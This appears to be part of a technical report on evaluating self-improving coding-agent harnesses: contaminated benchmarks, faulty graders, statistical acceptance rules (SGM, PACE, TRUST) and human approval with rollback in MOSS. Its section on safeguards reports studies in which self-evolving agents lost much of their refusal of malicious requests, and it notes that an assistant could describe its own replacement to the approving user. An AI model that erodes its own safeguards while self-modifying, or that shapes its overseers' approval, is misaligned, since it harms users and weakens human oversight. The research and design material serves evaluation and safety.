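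The best protection against recall is to use tasks the model cannot have seen, either because the team wrote them privately or because they are newer than the model. *VERSE* (2026), a system that evolves coding harnesses, uses three ordinary sets and a further test of 107 tasks, all newer than any task in those sets. For a harness comparison, the relevant date is the end of the model's training. Where new tasks are scarce, the operators can run both harnesses on a disguised copy of the old ones. If a gain disappears on the disguised tasks, it probably came from the model recalling the originals.

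Some tasks' environments contain the answer, so the model can find it without having memorized it. For example, a repository's history may include the later commit that fixed the bug. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) therefore bars agents from fetching web pages and from using Git commands that display history. Where it cannot disable those commands, it counts any successful run that used them as a failure. Such a ban also rules out harness changes that users might want, such as a tool for reading a project's history. Deleting the later commits from the test environment removes the fix without banning the commands, so the test can still evaluate such a tool fairly.

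### Faulty graders

A hidden, unfamiliar task is of little use if its grader is wrong. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task's tests required a function named get_annotation, which the bug report does not mention. In 26 others, the tests checked for features the description did not specify, and the remaining 7 had other defects.

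The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where one would expect more faulty tests. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best model's score at the time of the audit, 80.9%.

Faulty tests also make exposure a bigger problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests checked for a parameter that the task description did not require, and the model's reasoning referred to the Django release that introduced it. Passing a task like this mainly shows that the model remembers the project.

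OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The engineers in this second audit often found tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The first audit was unlikely to find such tests because it covered only tasks that models failed.

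In a harness comparison, a test that rejects correct work usually wastes the task, because both harnesses fail it. A test that accepts incomplete work rewards any change that makes the agent stop early, so an audit of the selection set has to include passed tasks as well as failed ones.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* uses a quick first filter for code-editing tasks. It keeps a task only if the grader accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty change, which rules out graders that accept everything. The filter cannot detect a test that requires one particular function name, because the reference solution uses that name.

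### What to freeze, and when to start a new version

Besides the versions of the model and the grader, the operators must freeze the tasks and their split, the environment, and the limits on time and text. Zhang and colleagues also fix the model's sampling settings. *HarnessFlow* (2026), another system that searches for better harnesses, records the exact revision of each starting harness and sends every candidate's model calls through the same client program.

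Some of these are harder to keep constant than others. A provider may update a hosted model without changing its name, so the operators should request a dated version where one exists and periodically rerun an unchanged harness to detect drift. An environment that includes the live web cannot be kept constant. Zhang and colleagues left out 25 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks because they depended on unstable web resources or needed images. Whether a task finishes within its time limit depends on how quickly the provider's servers respond, so a harness tested on a busy afternoon may time out more often than one tested at night. Alternating runs of the old and new harness within the same hours spreads this effect over both.

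The rule for repeating a run also needs to be fixed before the test starts. Xu reasonably repeats runs that fail because of network interruptions or provider errors. But if someone decides case by case which runs to repeat after seeing the scores, they may allow more repeats for the harness they favour.

A frozen test goes out of date, and the operators then have to issue a new version.

| Reason for a new version | What to change |
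|---|---|
| The agent gets a different model | Measure the current harness again; check whether the new model knows the tasks |
| Users bring different work | Draw new tasks, keeping the same rule for grouping them |
| Somebody finds a fault in the grader | Repair or remove the affected tasks and score the stored results again |
| Scores are close to zero or to full marks | Add easier or harder tasks |

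The last row is about whether an improvement can show up in the score. If the current harness solves 48 of 50 tasks, even a perfect change can gain only two. If it solves none, a change may remove one of several obstacles on every task and still leave the score at zero. A test with scores near full marks can still catch regressions, meaning tasks that worked before a change and fail after it, so the operators can keep running it after they stop using it to look for gains.

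Scores from two versions of the test are not comparable, but the difference between two harnesses can be compared across versions. If the same harness scores 62% on version 1 and 48% on version 2, the new tasks are harder. For a few rounds, the operators can run the current harness and each candidate on both versions, using version 1 to decide which candidates to accept until the rounds end and version 2 after that. If a candidate gains 4 points on version 1 but loses 3 on version 2, and chance would not explain the discrepancy, the results on individual tasks should show which kind of work version 1 lacked.

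Changing one thing at a time makes the overlap easier to interpret. After repairing a grader, the operators can apply the old and new versions to the same stored results, so that any difference comes from the grader. After changing the model, they need to measure both the starting harness and the current one with each model, for four measurements in total. If the current harness beat the starting one by 12 points with the old model but by only 2 with the new one, most of the accumulated changes no longer help.

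Retired tasks can join the search tasks. Meiklejohn similarly uses recordings for debugging after they have been used in an evaluation. Once retired tasks have been used to develop a harness, they cannot return to a hidden set for that harness's descendants.

### What a pass rate leaves out

A pass rate counts every pass equally, however much text or time the run used. On the 110 newer tasks of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had the same pass rate with and without the disguise, but it read 22% more text with it. Two harnesses can differ in the same way, which matters to a company that pays by the amount of text. A strict time limit makes slow runs count as failures, but it doesn't distinguish between runs that finish within the limit.

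All failures also count equally in the pass rate. Leaving a bug unfixed and deleting a customer's database each count as one failed task. The deletion may also be too rare to appear in the test. If it happens once in 500 runs, a test of 50 runs has about a 10% chance of including it. The operators therefore have to write tasks that make such accidents more likely, such as a request to clear disk space on a machine where the largest files are the only backups.

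An average over many tasks can hide a serious loss in one category. Late in one of Xu's searches, the proposer added a rule that made one category of tasks in GAIA2, one of five benchmarks, impossible to complete. The GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38 points, while the average over all five benchmarks fell by 2.69. Before writing the rule, the proposer had read the results of 20 older tasks that the system reran as a reminder, but none were from that category. A test for regressions needs at least a few tasks from every category that users depend on, and a separate score for each category.

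Damage to safeguards is the hardest to detect, because ordinary tasks never trigger them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents refused requests for malicious code before and after improving themselves. In one of two experiments that kept the model fixed, the workflow optimiser AFlow ran for 20 rounds on harmless programming exercises, and the agent's refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% of the malicious requests. The optimised workflow produced three solutions and selected one. This looked harmless, but the selection step could prefer the most detailed solution, which for a malicious request was the most harmful one.

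In the second experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, distilling strategies from its earlier attempts into its memory. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. When Shao and colleagues told the model to treat the memories as references only, the rate rose to 66.9%. Each result describes a single evolved agent, so the size of the drop could differ in another run, but neither programming benchmark contained anything that could have revealed it.

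*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) keeps the model fixed while agents build up memories, in one setting from harmless household tasks alone, and compares the share of attacks that succeed before and after. A team can easily copy this design by running a hidden set of attack requests on every candidate configuration.

### Checks that a change must not fail

Adding these measures into a single weighted score lets a large enough gain in passed tasks outweigh a loss of refusals. *HarnessForge* keeps several measures separate and prefers past harnesses on or near the Pareto frontier. A harness is on the frontier if no other harness is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This approach avoids choosing weights, but a cheap, capable harness that refuses nothing can also be on the frontier.

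Separate limits avoid both problems. The acceptance rule keeps a new harness H′ in place of H only if

P(H′) ≥ P(H) + m, and Cⱼ(H′) ≤ Lⱼ for every j.

Here P is the pass rate on the selection set and m is the required margin. Each Cⱼ is a measure that must not get worse, such as the cost per task, the failure rate in one category or the share of malicious requests carried out, and Lⱼ is its limit. The operators should set the limits once, from the starting harness's results, because if each change may be one point worse than its predecessor, twenty accepted changes can lose twenty points in total without breaking the rule. These measures vary by chance, as pass rates do, so the limits need some tolerance, except for outcomes so severe that a single case should block the change.

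Self-Harness has no such checks. Under its rule, a change must raise the number of passed tasks on either the search tasks or the selection set and lower it on neither. Zhang and colleagues write that changes with higher stakes would need stronger rules. They see Self-Harness as a step toward harness changes that leave a record and that engineers can test and reverse. Xu advises keeping safeguards outside the harness, where the agent cannot delete them, and reviewing evolved code before using it.

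### Approval and rollback in MOSS

In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built human approval and rollback into an agent that people use. MOSS rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works through channels such as Slack and Discord. MOSS collects parts of conversations in which the assistant did badly. A separate coding agent then diagnoses the cause, plans a repair and writes it, with one review after the plan and another after the code. The changed assistant attempts each of the same requests several times, in temporary containers without access to the user's data.

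If the results are good enough, MOSS notifies the user and waits for approval. The user can inspect the plan, the code and the scores before deciding. If the user approves, a supervising program outside the assistant's container restarts the assistant from the new version. For 90 seconds, the supervisor checks every five seconds whether the assistant is running and responding. Three successful checks in a row make the change permanent. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last version known to work, which it looks up in a separate record so that a faulty request cannot misdirect it.

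These checks show that the new version runs, but an assistant that answered every question wrongly would pass them. Operators who want rollback to cover bad answers have to keep measuring answer quality in live use and be able to return to the old version days later. Even then, rollback restores only the program. It cannot recall an email the faulty version sent, and because both versions share the user's stored data, anything the faulty version wrote there remains.

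Cai and colleagues tested the whole process on four auditing tasks. The mean score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one change, but they measured this on the same four tasks whose failures MOSS had set out to repair. The four were also two tasks in two languages each, so a split by group would count them as two. Approval was automatic in this run, so the experiment did not test whether users catch bad changes.

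In ordinary use, MOSS judges a repair by comparing the new attempts with the original conversations, which it picked because they had gone badly. Some of them will have gone badly by chance, and the unchanged assistant would do better on a second try, so a useless change can look like a repair. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one would remove this bias, and a hidden selection set would show whether the repair helps with anything else.

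The user normally approves a change by talking to the assistant, so the program being replaced can describe its own replacement. For a change to payment rules or access rights, the supervising program should send the approval request itself and attach the changed code and the result of each check.

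## Telling a real improvement from chance

Suppose an agent passes 25 of 50 hidden tasks under its old harness and 30 under a changed one. The change may have raised its true pass rate by ten percentage points, or it may have done nothing and the agent was luckier the second time. An acceptance rule is used to distinguish between these explanations on limited evidence, hundreds of times in a long search.

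### Variation between tasks and between runs

Luck enters in two ways. The 50 tasks are a sample of the work the agent might meet, and another sample could be easier or harder. The agent's results also vary from run to run. Write pᵢ for the probability that the agent passes task i on a single attempt. If the test has n tasks drawn at random and the agent attempts each of them k times, the standard error of its pass rate is

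SE = √[(B + W/k) / n].

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over all tasks of that kind. B is the variance of pᵢ from task to task, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between runs of one task. B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate, so with one attempt per task the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For 25 passes in 50 tasks, that is about 7 percentage points.

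Repeating attempts at the same tasks reduces only the W part. Suppose the agent passes half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so that B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. One attempt at each of 50 tasks gives a standard error of 7.1 points, and ten attempts at each give 5.8 points. If the operators spent the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

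They would also get 2.2 by mistake if they counted ten attempts at 50 tasks as 500 separate results. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. Tasks from one repository cause the same problem, because they tend to pass or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with a term for tasks in the same group. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, the corrected error is

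√[SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where sᵢ is the score on task i, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks in the same group. If 50 tasks come from ten repositories with five tasks each, and all five always pass or fail together, the formula gives 15.8 points instead of 7.1. That is the standard error of a test with ten tasks.

### Running both harnesses on the same tasks

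To decide on a change, the operators need only the difference between two harnesses. If both attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. The variance of a difference is

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 · Cov(new, old),

and shared tasks make the covariance positive. Take the agent with the easy and hard halves again, and a change that does nothing. Each harness has a variance of 0.25 per task, and their covariance is 0.16, so the variance of the difference is 0.18. With separate tasks for each harness it would be 0.50. On 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 6 points with shared tasks and 10 with separate ones, and separate tests would need about 139 tasks each to match the shared one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally, since the extra precision costs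 nothing.

Repeated attempts also help more in a paired comparison, because most of the remaining noise is variation between runs. Ten attempts per task would reduce the 6 points to 1.9 at best, if the change affects every task equally. If it helps some tasks and hurts others, only more tasks can average out the variation in its effect.

With one attempt per task, the comparison comes down to two counts. Let b be the number of tasks that only the new harness passes and c the number that only the old one passes. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't contribute to the difference. It equals (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

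√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

If the totals are 25 and 30, b − c is 5, but b + c is still unknown, and the strength of the evidence depends on b + c.

| Only new passes | Only old passes | Difference | Standard error | Ratio | Chance of a result this good from a useless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 points | 4.2 points | 2.4 | 3% |
| 7 | 2 | 10 points | 5.8 points | 1.7 | 9% |
| 15 | 10 | 10 points | 9.9 points | 1.0 | 21% |

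The last column treats each disputed task as a coin toss, since a useless change is as likely to win one as to lose it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* describes the usual convention, which counts a ratio above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant because a ratio that extreme occurs only 5% of the time when there is no difference. A ratio above 1 or below −1 occurs 32% of the time. An evaluation server that stores only the two total scores can't compute the ratio, because the totals don't show how many tasks were disputed.

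### The gains in Self-Harness

The pass rates published for Self-Harness allow a rougher calculation. Zhang and colleagues ran every candidate twice on each task. They don't say how they split their 64-task Terminal-Bench subset, but 43 search tasks and 21 selection tasks would fit, because all twelve rates they report for the two parts then correspond to whole numbers of passes out of 86 or 42 attempts. They do state the split for the other two benchmarks, which gives 66 selection attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 180 on AppWorld.

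| Model and selection set | Passes before | Passes after | Gain | Standard error if attempts were independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, Terminal-Bench | 17 of 42 | 26 of 42 | 21.4 points | 10.7 points | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 12 of 66 | 26 of 66 | 21.2 points | 7.7 points | 2.8 |
| GLM-5, SWE-bench Verified | 32 of 66 | 33 of 66 | 1.5 points | 8.7 points | 0.2 |
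| GLM-5, AppWorld | 74 of 180 | 140 of 180 | 36.7 points | 4.8 points | 7.6 |

The attempts were not independent. Two attempts at the same task tend to agree, which makes the true error larger than the table gives, but running both harnesses on the same tasks makes it smaller. MiniMax M2.5's rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, the largest relative gain that Zhang and colleagues report on hidden Terminal-Bench tasks for a model other than Qwen3.5. Depending on the task-by-task results, those totals are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 1 to nearly 4, so the gain could be strong evidence of a real improvement or hardly any.

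GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on SWE-bench is one additional pass, which is no evidence of a real improvement. Its gain on AppWorld is far too large to be due to chance. Even if the two attempts at each task always agreed, leaving only 90 independent results, the ratio would be 5.4.

All these scores come from the selection set, so the search had already favoured harnesses that did well on it. Zhang and colleagues stress that all nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both parts. This is weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be, because their rule rejects any change that lowers the score on either part.

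### How often a useless change passes

The Self-Harness rule keeps a change that gains on one set and loses on neither, so the chance of a tie determines how often a useless change passes. Assume that every attempt, under either harness, passes with probability 50% and that all attempts are independent. On 86 attempts each, the two harnesses tie 6.1% of the time, and on 42 attempts each, 8.7%. When they don't tie, either is equally likely to lead. The new harness therefore does at least as well with probability

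(1 + 0.061)/2 = 53.0% on the search tasks, and (1 + 0.087)/2 = 54.3% on the selection set.

It does so on both sets 28.8% of the time. The rule rejects ties on both sets, which make up 0.5% of cases, so about 28% remain.

The 50% pass rate has little effect on how often a useless change passes. If the tasks split into an easy half and a hard half as before, ties become more common and the figure rises to about 30%. The size of the test also has surprisingly little effect. With thousands of tasks, exact ties almost disappear, but the figure falls only to 25%, because a useless change still comes out ahead on each set half the time. More tasks do protect against harmful changes. A change that lowers the pass rate from 50% to 45% passes about 10% of the time with 86 and 42 attempts, and would almost never pass on a much larger test.

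Self-Harness measures the current harness once per round and compares all of that round's candidates with that result. If the current harness scores low by chance, several useless candidates can pass together. With four useless candidates per round, the rule accepts an average of 1.1 per round, but these acceptances tend to fall in the same rounds.

Requiring a minimum gain, or margin, directly lowers the rate of false acceptance, which means keeping a change that brings no real improvement. Setting it at 1.64 standard errors of the difference lets about 5% of useless changes through. On 50 shared tasks with a standard error of 6 points, the margin is about 10 points, and a change that is truly worth 10 points would then fail half the time. To accept a real gain of size d 80% of the time, a test needs roughly

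n = (1.64 + 0.84)² · V / d²

tasks, where V is the variance of the difference per task. With V at 0.18, a gain of 15 points needs about 50 tasks, a gain of 5 points about 445, and a gain of 3 points more than 1,200. *evalci* includes a function for this kind of calculation, prompted by an earlier finding that standard test sets in language research were too small for many of the effects that papers reported as significant.

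### One error budget for the whole search

If a rule lets 5% of useless changes through, a search that tries 100 useless changes will accept five of them on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%. The textbook correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but an agent that keeps improving itself doesn't know in advance how many tests there will be. Other corrections, including those in evalci, require a finished list of comparisons, but an agent has to act on each result before it writes the next change.

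Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, divide one error budget among all changes, however many there turn out to be. The name is short for Statistical Gödel Machine, because the system puts statistical evidence where Schmidhuber's machine required a proof. A cheap screening picks out promising candidates, and each of these goes on to a confirmation test with new observations. In the revised version of the paper, the k-th confirmation test may falsely accept a change with probability at most

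αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)),

where δ is the budget for the entire search. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms of the sum cancel one another and the total never exceeds δ. The probability of even one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays below δ too. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. A test uses up its share whether or not it accepts the change.

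Wu and colleagues tried this on a numerical integration program whose only setting was how finely to divide the interval. They ran 2,000 searches for each method and knew the true quality of every setting.

| Method | Searches with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Paired evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| A separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
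| SGM | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Most of the benefit came from having a confirmation test at all, and the shared budget only increased the number of evaluations. With a stricter limit on numerical error, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as SGM with less than a third of the evaluations.

A simulation with 40 rounds per search shows that the shared budget can lose useful changes. The candidates were a mixture of helpful, neutral and harmful changes. SGM made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of searches, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate 5% tests, but it ended with lower utility and used more evaluations in all four settings. Where the largest available improvement was small, SGM kept 0.32 improvements per search, while the separate tests kept 1.30. At least 98.7% of the reduction in false acceptances came from searches in which the separate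 tests had accepted a neutral change but no harmful one, so SGM gave up useful changes mainly to keep out harmless ones.

Part of the loss is unavoidable when a test gets so small a share of the budget. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with at most 512 observations, SGM's own test accepts that small improvement 4.6% of the time at the tenth confirmation, while the best possible test would accept it 14.6% of the time. They also prove that if each test can gather only a limited amount of evidence and the shares of the budget keep shrinking in this way, the total number of acceptances is finite. The search therefore eventually stops changing the system, though the proof gives no useful estimate of when. Collecting more evidence for later tests is one way to avoid this limit.

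In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and used SGM to decide whether to accept changes to the learning rate. The first change gained 11.9 points over 25,000 paired draws from a pool of images, and SGM accepted it. The second was 0.4 points better in development. In confirmation, however, the new version was right and the old one wrong on 401 images, while the reverse was true on 405, so SGM kept the old version. On 12,804 images set aside for a final audit, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better. None of the three experiments involved an agent's harness.

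The original version of the paper reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, an image benchmark. According to the revision, that number came from a different baseline comparison, and the 30 matched pairs show a gain of 1.5 points. The revision also no longer counts the gains on CIFAR-10 and a reinforcement-learning task as certified, because the bounds shown for them don't exclude zero.

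### Betting on each paired result

Running all 512 observations for a change that is plainly good wastes money, but stopping as soon as the score looks significant is unsafe. Checking an ordinary 5% test after every task raises the real error rate far above 5%, because each check is another opportunity for a chance result to look significant. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that stays valid however often the system checks it. The method works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the new harness is better.

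Both harnesses attempt the same tasks in turn, and the bets concern only tasks that exactly one of them passes. Before each such result, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on the new harness. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. After b wins and c losses, the wealth is

E = (1 + λ)ᵇ · (1 − λ)ᶜ.

If the new harness is no better, it wins at most half of these disputed tasks. The expected multiplier is then at most ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. PACE accepts the change once the wealth reaches 1/α.

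The error limit follows from that expectation. Suppose that, when a change is useless, the gambler's wealth has probability q of ever reaching 1/α, and the gambler stops playing at that moment. The average final wealth is then at least q/α, since wealth is never negative. But no plan for when to stop can make a fair or unfavourable game profitable on average, so the average is at most the starting wealth of 1. Hence q/α ≤ 1, so q is at most α. This result is Ville's inequality. It holds for any number of tasks, so the system can check the wealth after every one.

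ZayxShawn sets λ at one half and α at 0.05, so the wealth has to reach 20. A change with no losses needs eight wins, which bring the wealth to 25.6, since seven bring it only to 17.1. With one loss it needs ten wins, and with two losses, eleven. A test that checks the results only once, after a number of disputed tasks fixed in advance, could accept a change after five wins in five, because a useless change would do that well only 3% of the time. ZayxShawn's test requires three more wins to allow stopping at any point.

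PACE can reject good changes when the test set is small. If a change repairs 5 of 40 tasks and breaks none, it raises the score on that set by 12.5 points, but five wins bring the wealth only to 7.6, which is too low for PACE to accept the change. PACE can also miss small improvements if the stake is too large. With λ at one half, wealth grows in the long run only if the new harness wins more than 63% of the disputed tasks. A change that wins 60% is a real improvement, but its wealth will usually shrink as more tasks are run. With a smaller stake, PACE would eventually detect such a change, but it would need more wins to accept an obvious one. SGM's simulation had the same problem, since its fixed stake of 0.2 tended to lose wealth on the small improvements.

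PACE's guarantee assumes that, given all the results so far, a useless change has at most an even chance of winning the next disputed task. Grouped tasks can violate this. If the server runs eight tasks from one repository in a row, and the change happens to suit that repository, eight wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Two attempts at the same task aren't independent evidence either. The assumption may also fail because the proposer learned from earlier results on the same tasks, so its next change may win on them without being better elsewhere. ZayxShawn doesn't claim a proof for the whole loop and relies on experiments there.

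The limit also applies to each change separately, so a search with 100 useless candidates may still accept up to five of them on average. ZayxShawn tried a version that shares an error budget across the search, but it sometimes missed the only real improvement.

### What PACE kept and what it lost

ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that scores higher. The tests used small Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. The acceptance rules used 40 problems, and ZayxShawn used 120 held-out problems to check whether each accepted edit had helped.

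In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known, large improvement. Greedy acceptance kept about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of these brought no gain on the 120 problems. In every run, PACE kept only the edit that removed the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE raised it by 74 points and greedy acceptance by 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that ZayxShawn doesn't treat the difference as established.

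PACE also needed fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance (1,712 against 2,080 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model) because it could stop early and never went beyond the 40 problems that greedy acceptance used. SGM's confirmation tests, by contrast, require more observations after the screening. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems made the same decisions as PACE in these runs, so the experiment supports testing for chance more than the betting form of the test.

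When the harmful instruction was milder, and removing it added about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, though 17% of the edits it kept were harmful. ZayxShawn concludes that PACE is the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than keeping a bad edit.

In other runs, no large improvement was available, and the agent's answers varied from one attempt to the next. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% failed the check, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE kept fewer than one edit per run, and accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value. The other statistical tests did about as well.

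The experiments are small. In the runs with a planted improvement, PACE accepted a change only five times per model, and none of those acceptances was false. Even if 45% of PACE's acceptances were false in the long run, five would all be correct about one time in twenty. The proof gives a better reason to expect a low rate, provided the bets are fair.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

SGM limits the chance of a single false acceptance in the whole search, and PACE limits it for each change. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the share of bad changes among those the search accepts. If R is the number of accepted changes and F the number of these that make the agent worse by at least ε, their method, TRUST, keeps

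E[F / max(R, 1)] ≤ q,

where E stands for the average over possible searches and q is the share the operators will tolerate. One bad change among ten good ones may be acceptable if the operators can restore an earlier version. If a single bad change could do lasting damage, SGM's stricter limit fits better.

Limiting the share of accepted changes that are bad allows the threshold to fall as more changes are accepted. With the default allocation, a q of 0.30 and 30 rounds, the first candidate has to reach a wealth of 100. After four acceptances, a candidate needs only 20, because one bad change would then be a smaller share of the accepted changes. Under SGM with a budget of 5%, by contrast, the threshold rises from 40 at the first confirmation to 2,200 at the tenth. TRUST also uses a language model to read each proposal and the search history, and to allocate more of the budget to candidates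 that look promising. Bad advice from that model can waste the budget, but it doesn't invalidate the limit, because TRUST fixes each threshold before the validation run.

SGM and PACE require evidence that a change is better, while TRUST requires evidence that it is not worse by a tolerance ε or more. Gao and colleagues set ε at 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A tie therefore counts slightly in the new harness's favour. With a stake of one half, 56 straight ties on tasks the search has not used before would raise the wealth to 20, so a change that does nothing can pass. Several accepted changes could also each lower the score by a few points without counting as errors. Gao and colleagues allow for such losses in their lower bound on the final gain.

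Finally, TRUST corrects for tasks that earlier rounds have already used. When a task may be a repeat, the new harness has to do slightly better on it for the wealth to grow. The guarantee holds only if this correction, β, is at least as large as the real bias, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from data.

The experiment compared the rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, each with two language models. The agent could change its reasoning, routing, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. The selection set had 200 examples and the final test set had 300. Each combination of benchmark and model ran five times, and the table gives averages over the six combinations.

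| Rule | Final gain | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% |

Greedy acceptance did better here than in the PACE experiments. It kept many useless changes, but it kept half of the real improvements and finished ahead of TRUST in two of the six combinations. However, it was unstable. At its worst point, a greedy search had lost an average of 5 points that it had already gained, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

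TRUST finished ahead of PACE in all six combinations, but with five runs each, the lead exceeds two standard errors in only one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the programming benchmark. The language model's advice raised the final score on one question-answering benchmark from 43.8% to 44.9%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

SGM's poor result is due as much to the tests as to the budget. Gao and colleagues used the bounds from the original paper. The Hoeffding bound allows for the most variable scores possible, so even with all 200 examples and a full 5% error allowance for one change, the change would need an average gain of more than 17 points to pass. The revised SGM uses betting and exact paired tests, which need less evidence, but the comparison doesn't include them.

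TRUST's proven guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. With the settings used, it allows an average of 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more. The 2.8% in the table was measured under a stricter definition, which counts every accepted change that brought no improvement. That rate depends on the changes these proposers happened to write, and a proposer that writes more harmful ones could raise it without violating the guarantee.

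## What happens when the same hidden tasks are used repeatedly

TRUST corrects for reused tasks with a number, β, that its operators have to guess. The harm from reuse depends on how many tasks the hidden set contains, how many harnesses the server scores on it, and how much information about each result the server returns to the proposer. Computer scientists worked out much of this around 2015 for data analysis and machine-learning competitions, and a 2026 study applied it to AI agents. In harness search, these findings matter mainly for the selection set.

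### What a decision gives away

A proposer that never reads a hidden task still learns which of its changes were kept. Suppose it tries one rule about dates, one about currencies and one about time zones, and the server keeps only the rule about dates. The proposer can infer that dates matter in the hidden tasks and write five more rules about them. This is reasonable if users' requests involve dates just as often. But if the 100 hidden tasks happen to contain an unusual number of dates, the later rules are fitted to that coincidence, and the selection score overstates how much they help users.

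An agent that edits itself has to run the harness that results, so it always learns whether each change was kept or discarded, which is at least one bit of feedback per change.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the risk from reuse by counting the possible sets of answers the proposer could have received. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, they can have led to at most 2ᵏ different sequences of proposals. Suppose that for any one sequence, fixed in advance, the next harness would get a misleading score with probability at most p. The probability of a misleading score in the actual search is then at most 2ᵏ · p. Ten yes-or-no decisions can therefore multiply the risk by up to 1,024. Because p shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows, the bound can easily stay small with several thousand tasks, but not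 with 50.

### The best of forty equal candidates

As with the twenty useless changes described earlier, picking the highest-scoring candidate inflates the winner's score even if the proposer ignores the server's answers. Suppose 40 harnesses each pass half of all tasks, and the server scores each on the same 100 hidden tasks. Chance moves each score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), and the highest of 40 independent scores is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 61% on average, 11 points above its true pass rate. The table gives the average overstatement for other numbers of equally good candidates.

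| Candidates | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 40 | 10.8 points | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

These figures assume that the candidates' results are independent. Harnesses built around the same model tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which reduces the bias. If every candidate passes the same half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, their scores differ only by chance, and the winner of 40 scores an average of 6.5 points above its true pass rate instead of 10.8.

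The bias can grow much faster when later candidates build on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on Kaggle, a website where competitors submit predictions for hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, discards those that score below half, and takes the majority answer from the remaining lists for each label. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and taking the majority combines these slight advantages.

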